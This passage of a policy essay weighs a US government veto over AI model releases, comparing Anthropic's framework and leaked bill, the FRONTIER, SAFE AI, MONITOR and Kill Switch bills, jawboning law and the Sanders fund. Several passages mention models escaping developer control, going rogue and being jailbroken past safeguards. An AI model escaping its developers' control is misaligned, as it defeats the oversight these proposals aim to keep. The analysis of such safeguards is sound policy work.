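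That does not make it political abuse, because keeping plants open was an explicit term of the deal and Trump was not punishing a critic. He may have had an electoral motive, but he had lost Illinois in all three of his presidential campaigns, and the company's plan would have favoured Pennsylvania, a swing state.

U. S. Steel began restarting one of Granite City's blast furnaces in December 2025. On 30 March 2026 it announced that the furnace was producing steel again and that the company had hired about 400 people to support it (U. S. Steel, 2026). U. S. Steel attributed the restart to customer demand and ordinary planning, while Manufacturing Dive linked it to pressure from city and union officials. Trump's threat probably kept the slab work at Granite City in the autumn, but there is no good evidence that it caused the restart. The company's decisions after June 2027 will be more informative,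 because it will then be able to close the plant without government approval.

The share also gives the government little control over where the company expands. In June 2025 the union complained that the share would not stop Nippon Steel from shifting production from union plants in Pennsylvania to nonunion ones in Arkansas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s US Steel-Nippon Golden Share Complicates Labor Relations*. Mishra (2026), in *U. S. Steel begins work on $1.9bn iron plant in Arkansas*, reports that the company has now started a large project there. The new plant does not prove that the company is moving work out of Pennsylvania, but a power to forbid closures cannot make it invest more in its older plants than it has promised.

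### Public ownership: the Sanders bill and the OpenAI proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, also thinks elected government should control decisions that companies now make alone. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tax would cover companies with AI activities and at least $200 million in annual receipts. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business, and the public would own a stake only in that business. American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, notes that companies would have to pay with newly issued shares, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more for the public to own half.

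With half the votes, the public's representatives could defeat any shareholder proposal that needs a majority. But shareholders rarely vote on whether to release a product, so seats on the board would matter more. Sanders's article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, published before the bill, called for the federal government to hold the voting shares and have equal representation on each company's board. Directors with half the seats could probably block a release by refusing to approve it.

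*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes a bill that would put an independent commission of seven members in charge of the votes. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The commission would use its votes to block decisions "that hurt the American people", a far broader category than the four catastrophic risks on Amodei's list. Sanders therefore accepts wide discretion over what to block, but gives it to the commission rather than the president. That weakens the argument from elections, because voters could not remove the commissioners either.

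OpenAI's proposed 5 per cent stake is much smaller. The *Financial Times* reported the proposal in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were then at a very early stage, and OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give a similar share. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund and that chief executive Sam Altman presented the idea as a way to give the public a financial interest in the company.

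The reports do not mention whether these shares would carry voting rights or board seats. In June, WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) found no agreed terms and no clear legal authority for the transfer. The emphasis on sharing profits suggests control was not the aim. Even with votes, a 5 per cent stake could not block anything alone unless it came with special rights, as the single golden share in U.S. Steel does.

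A non-voting stake could still affect how officials use their other powers. Axios pointed out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release. If it owned part of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, it would lose money by blocking an OpenAI model and might gain by blocking an Anthropic one. Equal stakes in every large developer, which Sanders would require and OpenAI says it wants, would reduce that bias, but they would also give the government a financial reason to let all of these developers release risky models.

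### Can voters punish a misused veto?

The case for discretion depends heavily on elections, but voters can punish only the actions they know about. In the Granite City case they learned of the intervention from the *Wall Street Journal*, and an official then confirmed it anonymously, according to The Japan Times (2025). The White House acknowledged it three days later. Even then it was hard to tell who deserved credit for the company's reversal. The White House said Trump's threat had worked, but Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois Democrat in Congress, said in a post reproduced by Transport Topics that the company had reversed itself "after we put the pressure on". The White House was also happy to publicise this intervention. A president who privately threatened a company to silence a critic would have strong reason to keep the threat secret, and the company might too.

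Even if voters find out that a veto was abused, a veto against one company is a small matter to most of them, and they have one vote to cast on a president's entire record. A veto that saves a plant helps people who know they have been helped, while its costs are spread across shareholders, steel buyers and workers elsewhere. Voters may also like a veto that treats a company unfairly. In 2024 both parties' candidates opposed the Nippon Steel deal, so anyone who wanted it to go ahead had no major candidate to vote for. An AI developer is in a weaker position than a steelmaker, because it has fewer workers and no equivalent of a steel town to support it. The direct targets of the June 2026 export order were foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

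The U.S. Steel decisions also came from presidents who would never face voters again. Biden blocked the deal 17 days before leaving office. Trump approved it in his second term, after campaigning against it, and the Constitution bars him from being elected a third time. His personal consent rights last only while he is president, so he will never have to defend his use of them as a candidate. Voters can still punish his party, which gives its members of Congress some reason to object. A president in a final term has less need to win votes with a veto, but could still use one to settle a grudge or for private gain, without the prospect of an election to help restrain those motives.

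Elections are probably a better safeguard against a president who fails to block a dangerous model than against one who blocks a harmless model. If officials ignored a warning and a model then helped someone carry out a deadly attack, voters would know about the attack and many would blame the president. This gives presidents a strong incentive to block dangerous models. But elections give little protection to a developer whose harmless model a president has blocked, because the next one may be years away.

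## The view that a blocking power should be set in statute with checks

If elections do little to deter misuse of a veto, the law could do more. Many supporters of a government power to stop dangerous models, including AI safety groups, members of Congress from both parties, and Anthropic, also want Congress to decide in advance who may stop a model, what finding is required, how long the block can last, and how the company can object.

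### Why supporters want a statute

Supporters point out that the government already has a veto over new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that President Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and "in near-total secrecy". In its view, the June export order turned the administration's voluntary framework into an emerging system of "de facto licensing".

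The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reaches a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), although he wants a stronger veto. He thinks officials must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. They already do this, he writes, but in an ad hoc way that has damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. He prefers a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. On this view, rejecting a statute would leave the present veto in place without rules.

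A statute would also make a decision easier to check. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to use rules on emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence to address a worry about a jailbreak, and lawyers argued about whether those rules applied. If a law named the finding an official must make, a judge could ask whether the evidence supported it, and a company could ask whether a rival's model met the same test.

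But a statute would remove one obstacle to abuse, the legal uncertainty that officials face now. Lutnick's legal grounds were new, and a court might have rejected them. A president acting under a clear law would not face that risk, so the law's checks would have to restrain officials more than the uncertainty does.

Supporters also differ about whom they distrust. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. They did not trust AI companies to write their own rules, and they did not ask for any limits on how officials would use their new authority. Anthropic has written much more about those limits.

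### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) proposed rules in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The government could act on the four risks that Amodei has named. Automated AI research is one of them because it could speed up or worsen the other three.

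Most of the evidence would come from outside evaluators. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company about the level of risk. A company might choose a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

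A government agency would read these reports and look for four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place

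The agency could then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

Anthropic lists several "safeguards against overreach" that legislators could combine. Court enforcement would require the agency to sue to obtain any remedy. If a catastrophe was imminent, the law could allow a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. "Cabined discretion" would limit the agency to acting on the four violations, not on its own risk assessment. The agency would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and could not advantage or disadvantage a developer for reasons unrelated to its evaluation record or its models' dangerous capabilities. A developer could challenge a remedy through expedited judicial review.

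The rule on equal treatment directly targets political abuse, and it covers favours as well as punishments. But it would be hard to enforce against favours, because the framework lets a developer challenge a remedy, and a company whose rival has escaped a justified ban has no remedy to challenge.

Limiting an official's discretion helps protect developers when a ban requires a bad evaluation, because someone else writes the evaluations. But two of the four violations concern the evaluator and require no evidence that the model is dangerous. An official with a grudge could decide that a critic's evaluator was underqualified or had too little time, and then seek a ban on the critic's next model until another evaluator had done the work. Assigning evaluators at random would make this harder, because the official would have to reject an evaluator that the government itself had rated and chosen.

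Anthropic relies mainly on published criteria and the courts to check the power. It does not propose multi-key consent, an independent trustee, a vote in Congress or an expiry date.

Anthropic would be one of the few companies subject to these rules, and limits on officials would protect it from justified vetoes as well as spiteful ones. That is a reason to examine each safeguard for the harm it could do in a real emergency. The proposals are still worth considering, because Anthropic learned a good deal about how a veto can go wrong when officials blacklisted it in March and shut it out of its own market in June.

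### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the draft was its own. The draft requires a prior court order, one of the most restrictive options that the framework had offered legislators.

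*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

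Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case in court, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who believed that 50 people might soon die would be unlikely to ignore that risk, but in a close case the one-sided instruction would favour the developer.

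Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse", but that the bar must not be so high that officials never use it when they need to. He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can when a workplace or a chemical poses an urgent danger.

Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, where a regulator can weigh harms against benefits, while a mistake about an advanced AI model may be impossible to undo. He also noted that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He sees this as shutting something down first and arguing later, with a "fig leaf".

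Requiring a prior court order may be worthwhile even if it is largely a formality. Before a federal judge grants a temporary order without notice, the government normally has to set out specific facts in a sworn statement. In June, by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company only verbal evidence. Having to swear to the facts would make officials hesitate to bring a weak case, and would delay a strong one by perhaps a day. Critics have most reason to fear a version that requires the judge to hear both sides before the model is taken down, because the delay would be much longer.

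The requirement of an imminent risk could also exclude serious dangers. If a model made it somewhat easier to develop a dangerous virus, and experts expected someone to succeed within three years, the expected harm could be enormous, but a judge might not call it imminent. Cimino defended the figures for deaths and damage, which came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

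Hashim also objects to letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim's other objection is that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This restriction would prevent some abuse, because officials could not write a standard that only a critic's model fails. But poor audits would not help a developer facing a flimsy accusation, who would want a credible outside report to show the judge.

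The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. This would reduce the number of officials who could misuse a veto, but it would also remove the only other authority that could act if the federal government spared a friendly developer. After the backlash, Cimino said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it, partly to make clear that states could still regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

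In the same post, Cimino wrote that the draft would not replace the government's "other national security authorities or export controls". This seems to conflict with the rule that only a court can suspend a model, unless that rule covers only suspensions under the new law. If he is right, Lutnick could have issued the June order even with Anthropic's bill in force. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, which the government used in June, so an official there who expected to lose under the draft's very demanding court process could send an is-informed letter instead.

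Hashim thinks the draft is clearly the work of a company protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" targeted it. That seems a fair explanation of the court procedure, but it doesn't explain the gap for export controls, which leaves Anthropic exposed to a repeat of June.

### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to the LessWrong forum essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill on 23 July, with four cosponsors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had called the larger draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally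 joined it.

The July text contained the most detailed checks of any congressional proposal, including written findings and time limits on orders. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models and, as Hashim and colleagues report, sets no binding federal safety standards. Public accounts do not make clear whether the revised bill kept the time limits, which were among the July text's best protections against a vindictive order.

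Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary block releases and issue emergency orders. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and reserved for a "serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises developers due process but gives no details of notice, time limits or appeals.

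Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills, partly because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone used them. The other two bills leave testing to independent organisations. Government testers could warn the Secretary sooner. But the testing centre CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if it did the testing, the department would both produce the evidence and decide how to act on it. Under either of the other bills, a Secretary who wanted to block a critic's model would probably have to explain away an outsider's report.

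The timetable is another problem, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed parts, officials would hold the veto for a year and a half before they had the criteria meant to guide it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues more broadly that the Californian and federal proposals of that month allow emergency shutdowns without defining what evidence would justify one.

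Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A regulator with a grudge could hold up a company's licence by repeatedly asking for more tests, whereas under the other bills a Secretary would have to sign an order that the company could challenge.

A legal deadline for each decision would help, but Congress would have to choose what happened when the regulator missed it. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model, and automatic refusal would let the regulator block a model by stalling. Publishing the dates of every application and decision would be a simpler protection, because anyone could then see whether the president's critics waited longer than the president's friends. It is not clear from press coverage whether the bill contains either measure.

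Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the **AI Kill Switch Act** on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

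Consultation is much weaker than multi-key consent, since the Homeland Security Secretary could proceed despite two objections. The wording of the trigger matters even more. Many advanced models can cause catastrophic harm in the wrong hands, so a test based only on what a system could do would let an official block nearly any of them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power as limited to certain emergencies, which would narrow the power if the bill defines an emergency well.

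In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill but had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block certain models that it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

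Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl report that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources and does not establish what Anthropic objected to. If the report is accurate, Anthropic was able to delay the creation of a veto that would apply to it, and the public could not see the disputed terms.

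By October the Senate talks still seemed far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026). That month Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. It will also need the signature of the president whose officials it would restrain, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

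### How the proposals compare

In the table, "no" means the known design omits the safeguard. "Not known" means public accounts of the proposal do not make clear whether its text contains the safeguard.

| Proposal | Multi-key consent | Independent trustee | Legislative approval | Sunset clause | Published criteria | Mandatory disclosure | Expedited judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
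| Anthropic's framework | No | No | No | Only for provisional remedies | Yes: four violations | Evaluators' reviews, not officials' reasons | Yes, with prior court order as an option |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Not known | No | Not known | Not known | Yes: risk type, deaths, damage | Not known | Prior court order; speed not known |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not known | No | No: copies to Congress | For orders: 45 or 90 days | Partly: "imminent catastrophic risk" | To Congress | Expedited hearing on request |
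| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | No binding safety standards; blocking test not known | Not known | Not known |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Not known | No | Not known | Not known | Partly: government safety standards | Not known | "Due process"; form not known |
| MONITOR Act | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Senate draft | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Court challenge; speed not known |
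| AI Kill Switch Act | No: consultation only | No | Not known | Not known | Partly: "catastrophic harm" | Not known | Not known |

None of these proposals is known to give Congress a vote on an individual veto. Only Anthropic's two proposals are known to give the decision to someone the president cannot dismiss, in both cases a judge. The known checks are mostly criteria and hearings, which work best against an official who breaks the rules openly enough for a judge to notice.

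### A critic's model and thin evidence

Suppose a developer's chief executive has attacked the president's record, and the company is about to release a new model. Researchers at another firm tell the Commerce Secretary that they have bypassed one of the model's safeguards. The finding is real but minor, and the Secretary wants to use it to punish the company.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would base an order on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the flaw, but the Secretary could skip this step by declaring the danger too urgent. The order would take effect at once, and Congress would get a copy. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to defend the finding and would probably lose if the evidence were thin.

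By then the Secretary might already have achieved the real aim. A provisional order can last 45 days, and in June Anthropic accepted new commitments to the government within 18 days of the export order. If the hearing took three weeks to begin, a company under such an order might settle first, and the Secretary would not have to defend the finding.

The July text would still improve on what happened in June. The written finding would commit the Secretary to one explanation, which a court could compare with the evidence and with how the department treated similar models. In the blacklisting case, Judge Rita Lin inferred retaliation from inconsistencies of that kind. The order would also expire unless the Secretary made a new finding, whereas Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice".

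Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the Secretary could not stop the release alone. The department would have to persuade a judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The model would probably stay on sale while the judge considered the petition. A minor flaw would fall so far short of that threshold that competent lawyers would advise the Secretary not to file.

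The bill would also weaken private threats, because a company has much less to fear from an official who must first win a lawsuit than from one who can shut down a product immediately. The Secretary could still hint at filing a petition, and even a hopeless petition might scare customers or investors, but the company could refuse without risking an immediate shutdown.

Under either bill, the Secretary's best option might be to avoid the new law. Under the July FRONTIER text, an official could cite foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, instead of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's bill would allow the same thing if Cimino's description is correct. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid officials to use export controls to halt a model's release inside the United States, while still letting them stop a real transfer to a hostile army. The June order shows how hard it would be to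 separate the two, because it formally restricted only foreigners but still took the models away from everyone.

Now suppose that the Secretary is honest and researchers have shown that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but the developer refuses to delay the release. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary could stop the release that day. Under the leaked bill, stopping it would depend on whether a judge could issue a temporary order before hearing from the company and whether the judge considered the risk imminent even though nobody had yet tried to make the virus. If the developer published the model's weights in the meantime, winning the case would achieve very little.

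## The view that no procedure makes such a veto safe

If an official can get around a careful statute by citing an older law or making a private threat, Congress might do better not to create a veto at all. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, comes close to this position in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both outright government ownership of AI companies and "soft" versions such as minority stakes, because officials would choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He is mainly discussing ownership, but the objection also applies to a power to block one company's release. R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes his mid-June view that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down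 Anthropic".

In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) judged the June export order by four principles: people should know the rules that bind them, rules should apply to future conduct, officials should act only where they have clear authority, and like cases should be treated alike. Frazier found fault with the order on all four, because the public learned of it from Anthropic, hardly anyone had expected export controls, its legal basis was doubtful, and other developers also offered models with advanced hacking skills. But Frazier concluded that Congress should pass a law on AI governance, so the article supports a better procedure rather than no veto.

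The full argument against creating a veto makes four claims:

- an official can use a veto as leverage without ever issuing one
- companies that will need approval for later models do what officials ask
- a request leaves no document to publish and no decision to review
- the people whom a safeguard restrains can later weaken or repeal it

### Leverage from an unused veto

Broadcasting offers the best evidence of such leverage. The Federal Communications Commission licenses American television stations under a statute, and a station can challenge its decisions in court. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, has still frequently threatened to revoke licences over television programmes, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). Threats are easy for an official to make, and no court examines them unless somebody sues.

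AI developers are exposed to the same kind of pressure. R Street points out that people increasingly rely on what AI systems write and recommend to form beliefs. An official who could delay a new model might therefore ask its developer to change how the model answers questions about the president's record.

But officials can apply pressure without a veto. Republicans complain that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency pressed social media platforms over posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election, although it had no power to license them. A veto makes an official's threats more frightening, but less so if the official must go to court before using it, as under Anthropic's leaked bill.

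### When companies refuse

Tuccille (2026) argues in *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* that people who need official permission for many things cannot easily tell an official's preference from a threat. OpenAI's reluctant agreement to the staged release of GPT-5.6 fits this description.

Companies do sometimes resist. Technology executives reportedly persuaded Trump to postpone his AI executive order in May, but they had little to fear from objecting. The order was not yet in force, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, but it could keep selling to most other customers while it fought. U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel sued after President Biden had prohibited their deal, when they had little more to lose.

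In June, Anthropic disputed the evidence but complied the same day under threat of criminal penalties. These few cases suggest that companies resist mainly when they can keep doing business during the dispute, or when the government has already done the most harm it can. A veto over releases makes resistance harder because the company loses sales while it argues. Companies may give in less often than the public cases suggest, because a company that quietly refused a request and suffered nothing would have no reason to mention it.

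### *NRA v. Vullo*

The Supreme Court has ruled that informal pressure can violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, so the claim that nobody can review a request is too strong. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of threatening insurers with enforcement action unless they cut ties with the group. On 30 May 2024 the Court unanimously held that the NRA had plausibly alleged a violation. According to Axios' *Supreme Court sides with NRA over First Amendment lawsuit* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials cannot use their power "selectively to punish or suppress" speech.

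Sotomayor relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had pressed distributors not to carry books it found objectionable. The Free Speech Center's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes her principle that officials cannot do indirectly what the law bars them from doing directly. Officials may still argue for their views, and courts must draw what the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) calls "fine lines" between convincing a company and coercing it.

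The NRA won on the principle but never recovered damages from Vullo. In July 2025 a federal appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages when the law was unclear at the time. The court said the law had not clearly covered pressure on the "nonexpressive conduct of third parties" (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). On 23 February 2026, nearly eight years after the NRA first sued, the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal (SCOTUSblog, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

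An AI developer could use the ruling against an official who threatened it for criticising the government. It could also ask a judge to stop the threats, and qualified immunity would not prevent that. But it would need evidence of the threat and would have to be willing to sue. The NRA brought the New York case, not the insurers that Vullo had allegedly threatened. Likewise, an Anthropic customer sued over the June export order while Anthropic negotiated. If an official quietly told a cloud company to stop serving a developer, the developer might never learn why it had lost its supplier.

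The ruling also concerns only speech, so it would not obviously help a company whose model an official had delayed to benefit a rival or to extract a financial favour.

### Rules for informal pressure

Congress is considering the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a bill that directly addresses "jawboning", or pressing private companies to suppress speech. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden introduced it in June. They argue in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* that victims struggle to uncover private contacts between officials and companies, and that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office.

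The bill would forbid federal officials to coerce an AI provider into a "content action", which means changing or removing information that an AI system produces, or limiting a content provider's interaction with the system. An implied threat would count as coercion. A judge would consider the official's tone, whether the government regulates the company, and whether the company acted against its own policies. Anyone harmed could sue, and the government would have to prove that an exception applied. If the government sought early dismissal, the judge could first give the plaintiff up to 30 days to gather evidence, and could extend that once. The extra time would help plaintiffs who suspect a threat but have no record of it.

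An official who threatened a developer over a chatbot's political answers would probably break this rule. A demand to delay a whole model fits the definition less well, although a lawyer could argue that restricting a model to approved partners limits other people's interaction with it.

The bill's logging rules are broader. At least every 120 days, agencies would have to submit records of what their officials had told AI providers about "actual or potential expression" on their systems. The White House science office would publish summaries, and congressional committee leaders from both parties would see the full log. A request to hold back a model would arguably have to be logged. But the log would cover only messages from officials to companies, so it would omit the June call in which Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the White House. It would also exclude classified messages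 and rely partly on officials to report their own messages.

A log that agencies update every four months would have been too slow in June, when the export order lasted 18 days. A company could act faster by filing a complaint, which the science office would have to forward within 15 days to the agency's inspector general and to the same committee leaders. The minority party would then know about the threat even if the president's party wanted to ignore it.

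The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had objected that someone could sue an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model explaining how to enrich uranium. Her example is weak if the employee only asks, because the bill prohibits coercion. But officials sometimes need to insist, and although the bill exempts action under federal law, that law currently sets no standards for AI. A statutory veto would let officials insist lawfully, which is a good argument against the view that Congress should create no veto. However, a vaguely worded statute would also let them present ordinary threats as enforcement.

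When officials ask a company to delay a model, the bill would not require them to put the request in writing, name the legal power behind it, or withdraw it after a set time. Congress could add those rules without banning requests, and a company would then have a written record to show a judge.

### Can officials undo the safeguards?

Some safeguards are much easier to undo than others. Trump could have acted alone at any time to revoke the clause in his June executive order that disclaimed mandatory licences. A president needs majorities in both chambers of Congress to repeal a safeguard in a statute. Congress cannot repeal a constitutional rule like the one in *Vullo* by ordinary legislation, although the Supreme Court can narrow it.

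The possibility of repeal is also a poor reason to oppose a statute, because a Congress willing to strip the safeguards from a veto could create a veto without any. Critics have a better argument that Congress could weaken the safeguards gradually. Once a regulator has staff and a routine for approving models, few people will notice if Congress lengthens a time limit or widens a definition, whereas a bill to create a new power attracts months of scrutiny.

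### Would refusing to legislate remove the veto?

Supporters of a statute reply that the government intervened in 2026 under existing export and procurement laws. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order also relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Hendrix (2026) argues in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the export order showed the need for a more stable regulatory system.

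Four months later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. By then some AI companies had reason to prefer a statute. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that some in the industry longed for the kind of regulation they had faced under Biden.

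This reply defeats the argument for leaving the law as it is, but not an argument for cutting back the older powers. Congress could, for instance, declare that using a model remotely is not an export, or demand stronger evidence before a department blacklists an American company. These changes would remove the tools that officials used against Anthropic, but they would also leave officials without a clear way to stop a release that really did threaten many lives. A president who believed an attack was coming would probably stretch some other law rather than do nothing.

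### Alternatives to a veto

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the aims of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill but would tax AI companies instead of having the government own half their shares. They warn that a government with that stake would want the companies to grow, and might weaken regulation or suppress competition to help them. They say Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies but has not steered them towards greener policies. Their suggestions include a tax like Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use. They would also have governments run public AI models that private companies must match to win business. Switzerland has built one, Apertus, though they concede that it does not seriously compete with the best commercial models.

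Thierer also prefers broad taxes to ownership. A tax at one rate for everyone gives officials no votes to use against a critic, although they could still write exemptions for friends. Neither a tax nor a public AI model stops a private developer from releasing a dangerous model. Sanders and Schneier present public AI as an addition to regulation.

A non-voting stake would give officials no shareholder votes to use against a company, but they would still have a financial motive to favour it. R Street cites Deutsche Telekom, in which the German government kept a large stake after privatising it in 1996. The company lobbied for rules that protected its old copper network, and Germany fell behind other European countries in broadband, though the stake was probably not the only cause.

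Outside verifiers could judge whether a model is safe instead of officials. If the verifiers could only publish their findings, no official could use them to block a critic's model. But a reckless developer could ignore a bad report unless officials could also issue orders, as under the July FRONTIER text. Giving verifiers the power to stop a release would only transfer the veto to them, and officials could then pressure them.

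The Trump administration also drafted an order for a self-regulatory organisation of leading AI developers, but the plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. If such a body could block releases, established companies might use it to hold back a new competitor.

Winter and Bullock explain in *Radical Optionality* that Thierer has long argued for "permissionless innovation", in which the government mainly enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Under this approach, a developer could release a model without approval and would answer in court for any harm it caused. An official could not stop a harmless model by predicting a disaster, or delay a release to help a rival. Officials could still enforce existing laws selectively, as Vullo allegedly threatened to do to insurers under ordinary insurance law.

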